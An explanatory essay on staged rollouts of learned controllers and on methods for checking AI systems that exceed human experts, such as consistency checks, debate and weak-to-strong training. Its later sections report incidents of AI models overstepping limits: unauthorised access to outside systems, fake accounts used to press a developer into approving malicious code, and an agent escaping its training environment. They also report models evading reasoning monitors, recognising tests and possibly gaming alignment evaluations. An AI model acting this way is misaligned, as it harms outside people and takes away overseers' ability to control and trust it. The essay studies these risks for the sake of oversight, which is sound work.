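*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how, from 2016, a learned system at Google recommended cooling settings, which the operators checked and carried out. The operators learned some better practices from it, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment. But following the advice took too much work, so they asked whether the system could achieve similar savings without them carrying out its recommendations. This request is better evidence that the operators accepted the system than a developer's wish to move to the next stage would be, because the operators would have to deal with any failure.

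Under direct control, the system reads thousands of sensors every five minutes and predicts how much energy different combinations of actions would use. It discards actions for which its confidence is low and those that would break the operators' limits. The data centre's local controller then checks the chosen action against its own limits. If the system breaks a safety limit, control passes automatically and gradually to a neutral state. Operators can also return to the old rules at any time. Google deliberately started with a narrow range of permitted settings, which reduced the possible savings, and planned to widen it later.

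The reported saving rose from 12% to about 30% in nine months. The saving is relative to energy use per unit of cooling before AI control, so changes in weather, equipment or demand may account for part of it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because the public evidence does not rule out a different method based on prediction.

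### Alternating days in two buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports a later, fairer comparison, run with the equipment company Trane at two commercial facilities, one a university and the other a building with shops, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the learned controller and Trane's rule-based controller ran the cooling plant on alternate days. The team ignored the first two hours after each handover because the previous controller's decisions could still affect the results.

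They also compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and similar demand for cooling. If s<sub>b</sub> is the saving in one such group of hours and w<sub>b</sub> is the share of time that group accounts for, the overall saving is

S = Σ w<sub>b</sub> × s<sub>b</sub>

The learned controller saved 13% of the plant's energy at the mixed-use building and 9% at the university. It stayed within the comfort limits about as often as Trane's existing controller, which was a strong baseline because engineers had tuned it while preparing the sites for the trials.

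The savings were smaller in hot weather and at high demand, when the equipment was close to full capacity and the controller had fewer choices. Suppose a controller saves 15% in cool hours and 5% in hot ones. The average saving would be 12% in a trial with 70% cool hours, but 8% in one with 70% hot hours. The result of a three-month trial may therefore not hold for a whole year.

The learned controller saved energy partly by making the water that carries heat away from the chillers colder than the old rules did. This used more power in the cooling towers but saved more in the chillers. A Google operator had been amazed to see the data-centre system make unusually cold water in winter. In both cases, people could check the surprising decision against the energy meter.

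The *Survey* found no broad, lasting rollout from these trials by 2026. Luo and colleagues say that setting up each new building would have to take much less engineering work before the controllers could be used more widely.

### Loon's balloons over the Pacific

Loon, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, provided internet access from high-altitude balloons. A balloon can only rise or sink, so it steers by finding a height where the wind blows in a useful direction. Loon's engineers had spent years tuning a conventional controller called StationSeeker. *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020) describes how Loon and Google trained a replacement in simulation and put a safety layer around it.

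In July 2019, two balloons flew over Peru, one steered by the learned controller and the other by StationSeeker. The learned controller kept its balloon closer to the target throughout, but with one balloon each, the difference could have been luck. A 39-day test followed over the Pacific, at a place where StationSeeker was known to do very well. The goal was to stay within 50 kilometres of a fixed point. The learned controller flew for nearly 3,000 balloon-hours, an average of about three balloons at a time. It stayed in range more often than StationSeeker and used less power.

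Candido, who was Loon's chief technology officer and had helped to build StationSeeker, gives no percentages for either result. He says StationSeeker hurried towards the target, often overshot it and had to turn back, while the learned controller let the balloon drift anywhere within range. *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning*, by Bellemare, Candido and colleagues, describes the Pacific test as a controlled experiment. That design makes the test much better evidence than the Peru flight, although balloons in the same area share much of the same weather, so the 3,000 hours are not independent.

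Loon then used the learned controller in its normal operations, and Candido reports improvements on almost every measure. The company stopped operating in 2021, so the controller never built up a long service record. Loon published its flight data.

### What the live stages caught

The cooling trials had no accurate simulator, so the team began with records of the old controller. A network trained on these records predicted energy use well, but its predictions often did not depend on the actions it was supposed to choose between. The old controller nearly always took the same actions in the same situations, so the network could predict energy use from the situation alone. An ordinary accuracy test did not reveal this fault. The team found it by changing one action at a time, for example from two chillers to one, and checking whether the prediction changed as engineers expected.

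The team fixed much of the problem by choosing the network's inputs more carefully. But the network learned the effect of some water pumps only after they trained it exclusively on data from when it was in live control. They had about ten times as much data from the old controller, but the live data contained a greater variety of actions.

Live control also revealed mistakes in the limits. The controller had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the resulting measurements, and sometimes these left it with no permitted action. The team also noticed the old controller doing things that the new one was forbidden to do. They worked with Trane to relax the limits that were too strict. Temperature sensors also drifted out of calibration, and recalibrating them made their readings jump.

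The small interceptor drone had a fault that its simulator could not show, because each training run ended when the drone reached its target. In real flight, the drone carried on past the target, then turned sharply to find it again. In earlier flights, the policy had also received data only 10 to 20 times a second, although it had trained with 40 to 50 updates a second.

Officials have published few details of what the X-62A flights revealed. To go left in one missile-evasion run, the policy banked right and pushed the nose away from the turn, so the crew floated out of their seats. A flight test engineer on board called the flight "extremely nauseating". Whether the manoeuvre is a fault depends on whether the aircraft carries a crew.

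### How a rollout goes wrong

A stage can be too short to reveal rare failures. If a controller runs for T hours without a failure and the failure rate is constant, the 95% upper bound on that rate is about 3/T per hour. Seventeen hours without a failure, roughly the length of the X-62A's first AI tests, would rule out only rates above about one failure every six hours. After 3,000 hours without a failure, the bound would be one failure every 1,000 hours. Loon's longest flight lasted 312 days, or about 7,500 hours, so a controller that failed at that rate would fail seven or eight times, on average, during a flight of that length.

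*Supervisors stop paying attention* as failures become rarer. Suppose a policy fails in 1 run in 100 and the supervisor catches 95% of the failures. About 5 runs in 10,000 then end badly. An improved policy fails in 1 run in 1,000, but the supervisor has grown used to success and catches 40% of the failures. Now about 6 runs in 10,000 end badly, although the policy is ten times as reliable. Something similar can happen in the advice-only stage if operators approve every recommendation without checking it. Giving supervisors a specific job may help. In the cooling trials, the team found some of the excessive limits by regularly comparing the learned controller's decisions with the old controller's.

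Software changes can make earlier evidence out of date. According to The War Zone, engineers reprogrammed the X-62A's policies almost daily during the 21 flights before the dogfights, so those flights did not all test the same policy. Luo and colleagues retrained their controller every day and fixed software during the trials. Their savings are good evidence that the controller works when that team maintains it, but weaker evidence for any one version. After a change, a team can repeat a fixed set of tests, including every past failure, and return the controller to the last stage whose evidence still applies. Lockheed Martin says that it could send updates to the X-62A within hours, confident that they would work as expected. That confidence came from simulation, which could not reveal problems caused by anything the simulator left out.

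*Pressure to advance* can come from customers as well as developers. Luo and colleagues had a few weeks to match the old controller, with only about 300 new data points a day. In May 2024 the Air Force Secretary, Frank Kendall, flew in the X-62A for about an hour. Hatch and Kozaitis report in *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* that neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls. Kendall told Copp afterwards that he would trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons, though he also said that humans would always oversee their use. The flight tested how the AI manoeuvred, so it gave little evidence about whether the AI would choose the right target.

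DARPA's decision to skip the scaled-down aircraft looks more reasonable because the X-62A already had a safety pilot and automatic protection. But Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports that Valpiani told reporters there was no established way to certify an aircraft flown by machine learning. Without an outside standard, the people who want to move to the next stage may also decide whether the last one succeeded. The public accounts of the X-62A give the order of its tests but no numerical thresholds for moving on or going back. An independent reviewer with the power to stop the rollout would need those thresholds in advance, along with a record of every failed attempt and takeover.

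## Applying these checks to AI systems that exceed human experts

A reviewer of the X-62A would at least know what the aircraft was meant to do. General-purpose AI systems, such as the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, do many kinds of work, including proving theorems, writing software, forecasting events and drawing up plans. No single check suits all of these, and the results people can check with confidence are not always the most important.

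### Answers that are hard to find but easy to check

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. For example, the map

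F(x, y) = (x + y², y)

has the determinant 1 × 1 − 2y × 0 = 1, and subtracting the square of the second number from the first undoes it.

In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, disproved the Jacobian conjecture by announcing a map of three variables that meets its condition but has no inverse. He found it with Anthropic's model Fable 5, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the map is extremely quick to verify but that brute force was highly unlikely to find it.

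Anyone with algebra software can multiply out the determinant and see whether any variables remain. Two inputs that give the same output are enough to show that a map has no inverse. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) gives a computer-checked verification dated the day of the announcement.

The refutation doesn't depend on anyone understanding how Fable reached the map or why the map works. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, found simple properties that explain which terms appear in the map, but they could not explain its coefficients.

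Few important decisions come with a proof like this. The worth of a thirty-year energy plan, for example, depends on future events, and if a country adopts the plan, nobody will see how the alternatives would have done. Reviewers can check whether the costs add up and whether the plan breaks any laws, but a bad plan can pass both checks.

### Finding contradictions without knowing the answer

When nobody can tell whether an answer is right, it may still be possible to show that two answers cannot both be right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, put this in a general form. A tester finds a relation P between several inputs that guarantees a relation Q between the correct answers. If f is the model, it must then satisfy

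P(x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>, …) ⇒ Q(f(x<sub>1</sub>), f(x<sub>2</sub>), …)

A chess position without pawns or castling rights has the same value if someone rotates the board. If an engine scores the two versions differently, at least one score is wrong, although the tester may not know which.

Fluri and colleagues tried four such checks on Leela Chess Zero, an engine far stronger than any human. It scores positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, so a difference of 0.5 equals 25 percentage points in the chance of winning.

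| Change that should not affect the score | Positions tested | Score changed by more than 0.1 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the engine's own recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.07% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

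The first row probably exaggerates the problem, because the researchers generated those positions at random and such positions rarely arise in strong players' games. The other rows use positions from a database of real games. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate was 0%, because the move let White force checkmate.

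Letting the engine search eight times as many positions reduced the failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the positions that have produced the largest contradictions so far, found serious failures faster than random sampling did. With Leela at a higher search setting, 0.05% of random positions gave a difference above 0.5, compared with 0.2% to 0.5% of those from the genetic algorithm. But the algorithm found fewer small differences than random sampling, so a tester who counted every inconsistency equally might have concluded that it was the worse method.

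The researchers then tested language models' forecasts, where the truth was not yet available to anyone. The probabilities that an event will and will not happen should add up to 1, and rewording a question should not change the answer. For two events A and B, the forecasts should also satisfy Bayes' rule:

P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A)

The table gives the share of questions with a strong violation. For the last column, the researchers told GPT-4, which was OpenAI's best model at the time, to work out the opposite question and answer both together.

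| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, answering the opposite question too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Reworded question | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

Fluri and colleagues suggest that complicated checks like Bayes' rule may continue to expose errors as models improve. The table is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because part of the high failure rate for Bayes' rule comes from the scoring. The score is the square root of the difference between the rule's two sides, so a difference of just 0.04 counts as a strong violation. For an event and its opposite, the sum of the probabilities has to differ from 1 by 0.2.

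The last column is more worrying because the instruction nearly eliminated one kind of contradiction but did not reduce the other two. The increases are small, and the one for Bayes' rule amounts to five sets of questions out of 51, so they may be due to chance. But if developers train a model to avoid the contradictions they test for, they may learn little from those tests about the model's other beliefs.

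The method also works on decisions about people. For 78 of 1,560 suspects, GPT-3.5-turbo denied bail but would have granted it if the suspect's criminal record had been worse. A lawyer can see that the model has made a mistake without having a firm view on any of the 78 cases.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (December 2024), Daniel Paleka and colleagues measure a contradiction by how much money someone could make from it. Suppose a model gives each of two finalists a 60% chance of winning. A trader could sell a bet on each for 60 cents, collect $1.20, and pay out only $1 whoever wins. Paleka and colleagues found that forecasters with fewer such contradictions also tended to be more accurate. This is evidence that consistency can be used to estimate accuracy before the outcomes are known, at least for models that nobody has trained to be consistent.

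Passing every check does little to show that a system's judgements are correct. A chess engine that scored every position as a draw would pass all four chess checks, and a forecaster that always answered 50% would pass the three in the table. KataGo might misjudge rings in the same way on a mirrored board, in which case comparing the two boards would not reveal the error. Forecasts that people act on are also harder to check, because a prediction can change the event it is about. Fluri and colleagues say their method does not handle this.

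### Training a strong model with a weaker teacher

Consistency checks look for errors after training. People also need some way to train a system on tasks they cannot do well themselves. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, published in December 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this by letting a small model stand in for the human. They had it label a set of questions and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the larger model on the correct answers, to find out what it was capable of. The share of the gap that the student recovers is

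(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy with correct answers 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

GPT-4 recovered nearly 80% of the gap on language tasks when its teacher was about as capable as GPT-2, a model four years older. The researchers got this result by adding a term to the training that let GPT-4 keep its own answer where it was confident and the label disagreed. The share recovered was close to zero on chess puzzles with the weakest teachers, and it rarely exceeded 20% when the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Predicting these preferences is the closest of the three tasks to the way companies train chatbots, so the 80% figure is probably a poor guide to how well people could supervise a system that exceeds them.

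A strong student, like the chess networks that learned from amateurs, can discard its teacher's random errors more easily than the consistent ones, which it can learn to predict. Burns and colleagues also point out that GPT-4 had read a great deal of human writing about these tasks, so the weak labels mostly had to bring out knowledge it already had. A system with abilities that no person has written about may be harder to direct this way.

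### Letting two systems argue

Debate helps a judge check a system's answer by having a second system dispute it. Suppose one system gives the total of 1,024 numbers and a second disputes it, but the judge has time to look up only one number. The first system must state the totals of the two halves. If the overall total is wrong, at least one of these must be wrong too, and the second system disputes that half. Repeating this step for ten rounds leaves a single number, which the judge can look up to settle the dispute despite being unable to do the whole sum.

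In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems to debate each other before a judge. They proved that with ideal debaters, a judge who can check only short calculations could settle questions far too hard for the judge to answer alone. In their first experiment, the judge was a program that saw six pixels from an image of a handwritten digit. It identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when two debaters chose them.

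The best-known test of debate with human judges is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, which Akbir Khan and colleagues published in 2024. Two language models read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it before a judge who could not read the story. Human judges chose the correct answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%.

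These judges, however, could have understood the story if they had been given it, and the debaters could settle many points by quoting it. Later in 2024, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on tasks such as mathematics, where the debaters had no hidden text to quote. On those tasks, debate was not consistently better than letting the weak judge answer alone.

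Not every argument divides into checkable steps as neatly as a sum does. A dishonest debater may hide an error in a long argument so that no step looks worse than the others. An honest opponent can then know that the conclusion is false but be unable to show the judge where the error is. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a form of debate that avoids this problem in theory, provided that small errors in estimating the sub-claims do not change the conclusion much. Many real arguments may not meet that condition.

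### Success as the gap widens

All these methods depend on how much stronger the system is than its supervisor. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, published in 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues measured this by treating oversight as a game between two language models and giving each a rating, as in chess. Under the usual chess formula, a player who is D points weaker is expected to score

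1 / (1 + 10<sup>D/400</sup>)

which is 50% with no difference and about 9% with a difference of 400 points. General ability may help the overseer more than the system it oversees, or less, so the researchers fitted a separate curve for each side of four games.

They also considered a chain of supervision, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. They estimated that for a system 400 points stronger than the first overseer, the best such chain would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a game of finding hidden liars), 10.0% in finding malicious code, and 9.4% in a war game. The estimates were lower for larger gaps.

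These figures come from curves fitted to games between existing models, and they could be far off for systems that exceed human experts. The differences between tasks are probably more reliable than the figures. A chain also fails if any link fails. If five links each work 90% of the time and fail independently, the whole chain works only about 59% of the time.

### Where the comparison with machines breaks down

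Nobody can write a list of limits like the X-62A's for an AI system that uses the internet, because the harm done by an email or a change to a program depends on what the email says or what the change does. Run-time limits still help. A company can deny a model certain tools or confine it to a closed network, though someone then has to check that the network is closed.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four occasions when Claude, Anthropic's model, gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The outside partner that built the tests had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but the network was open by mistake. This was worse than an ordinary sim-to-real gap, because the model was acting on the real world while its instructions described a simulation.

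Anthropic found the first three incidents by scanning about 141,000 records of its tests. The fourth was in records that this scan had missed. The company then searched about 481 million records, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the first stage had flagged. The search found no further incidents of similar severity. No team of people could have read that many records, so using Claude was reasonable, but a model may overlook the same things when reviewing these records that it overlooked when it acted.

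A fallback is also harder to arrange. If a drafting assistant stops working, somebody can write the letter by hand, but nobody can recall a message it has already sent or data it has leaked. During development, the fallback is to stop. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from its closed training environment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying it did so "at a real competitive cost". That disadvantage makes stopping a less dependable fallback than a safety pilot.

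### When the system can tell that it is a test

The TCV plasma policy's sensor readings did not indicate whether anyone was testing it. A language model's input may reveal a test, because it describes the model's situation and tests often look artificial. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, published in November 2026, reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) had reported a similar problem with monitoring the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

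Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of situations when it does not suspect a test and never when it does. If it recognises 90% of tests, testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.1% of them. The formula for unbroken runs will also give an upper bound on the failure rate that is ten times too low. After 3,000 clean tests, the formula gives a bound of about 0.1%, but if the model recognised all but 300 of those tests, the bound should be about 1%. Testers do not know how many tests the model recognised, so they cannot tell how much to correct the bound.

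A model may behave well only in tests, but it may also behave worse because it mistakes real events for part of an exercise. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

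Newer models behaved better when the testers repeated the work. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about the reason, which could be better training or greater awareness of being tested. Good test results alone can't establish which is right, since both explanations predict them. Comparing results from tests that look artificial with results from tests built from ordinary use would help, although a model may recognise the second kind as tests too.

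METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, raised the same concern in March 2026 when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but thought that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. The tests had also missed some minor misbehaviour. METR was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Such use is good evidence about common faults, but weaker evidence about behaviour that a model might show only when the stakes are unusually high.

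### An assessment that rests on limited ability

Anthropic's argument that its models are safe has several layers. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. Later claims are that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage. If each layer were strong and independent, the argument could survive the failure of any one.

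In their METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low in July 2026, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The safeguards and alignment training mattered less to their conclusion. They thought the report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that the public version left out made them think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

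The outside review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages, but it removed nothing. Its willingness to let the reviewers publish such criticism is some reason to believe their other findings.

The argument that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause harm is sound as long as the model does lack that ability. But it gives no reason to trust the next, more capable model, and it needs a reliable upper limit on what the current one can do. Such limits are becoming harder to establish. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found that they were not hard enough to put an upper bound on the model's abilities. METR concluded from past trends, and from a little extra information from Anthropic, that the model probably could not fully automate research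 projects lasting several weeks. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's own best task-based tests no longer distinguish between strong models, and that the company had raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

### Successive limits on capability

If safety depends on people being able to supervise AI systems, one response is to limit the systems' abilities until supervision catches up. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed this in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. AI companies would agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed people, and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

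Altman and Brockman's proposal applies a staged rollout to a whole industry. It rightly puts evidence before each step but leaves out most of the procedure. Constantin points out that they do not say where the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored the limit. Each stage would also bring a new model, so the evidence from one stage might not carry over to the next. Anthropic's August report lists among its limitations that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

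The proposed yardstick is *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist made the case for it eight days earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, also published the company's own scores, although they show competitors where it stands. Training starts with prediction. A model sees large amounts of text and learns to give high probability to each next *token*, a word or part of a word. If p<sub>i</sub> is the probability it gave to the i-th token of a text that it has not seen before, its loss over N tokens is

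L = −(1/N) × Σ log p<sub>i</sub>

and its perplexity is e<sup>L</sup>. A model that gives three tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. On average, it is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens.

Four days after the Altman and Brockman statement, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss figures and agreed that shared measures would be valuable, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss.

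*The measure misses the second stage of training.* After learning to predict text, models go through reinforcement learning, which teaches them to solve problems and write code. Loss does not register any improvement from this stage. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the scores that Kaplan used, on a combined measure of ability:

| OpenAI model | Loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
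| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower, and so better, than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A limit slightly below GPT-4's score might therefore have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released in that time.

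A company could game the loss by changing how it trains a model, so that the loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. Even honest companies' scores would be hard to compare, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 500, but one divides it into 250 tokens and the other into 200. Their losses per token are 2.0 and 2.5, and their perplexities are 7.4 and 12.2. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this problem, but differences in the training text are harder to correct for.

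A safety limit could increase the risk it was supposed to reduce, because it would push companies towards reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this stage carries a greater risk of teaching models to act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of the recent incidents.

Even if no one gamed it, a cap on loss would only partly slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that publicly available models whose perplexity stays the same improve 52% as fast as the best public models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If ability normally rose by 10 points a year, it would still rise by about 5 under the cap. Ivanov warns that the figure may not apply to the leading companies' private models. Under a real cap, these companies would also shift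 effort to methods the cap doesn't restrict, so the slowdown might be smaller.

Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: the finished model's ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what matters, but they depend on tests that a model may recognise. Evasion is especially hard to measure, since a model that was very good at it might also be able to hide that skill. Loss is hard for a model to manipulate from within a test, because testers calculate it from the probabilities the model gives to ordinary text. It is therefore probably worth keeping as one measure among several, though it would make a poor limit by itself.

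### How much optimism is reasonable

Some of the evidence is encouraging. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, and AI developers can make more tasks quick to check, as software engineers do by writing automatic tests. Checkers can also improve along with the systems they check. An AI model can search for contradictions or read millions of records, and a debater that gets better at deceiving a judge may face an opponent that has improved just as much at exposing the deception. People can also act before they have a perfect method, as OpenAI did when it stopped some of its work after a single escape.

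But a check that works today may stop working once developers train against it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. She adds that when companies report good results on alignment tests, it is hard to know whether training just taught the models to game the tests. In a small and harmless case of the same problem, GPT-4's forecasts became more consistent only on the check its instructions targeted. Consistency checks and debate also work best on questions with a definite answer, but people will want AI advice on many questions that won't have one for years.

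The hopeful argument therefore depends heavily on tests that developers keep out of training and on people outside the company who can see the results. Outside access has improved somewhat. For an assessment in October 2026, Anthropic gave METR extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up its research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers can't judge this for themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers move faster.
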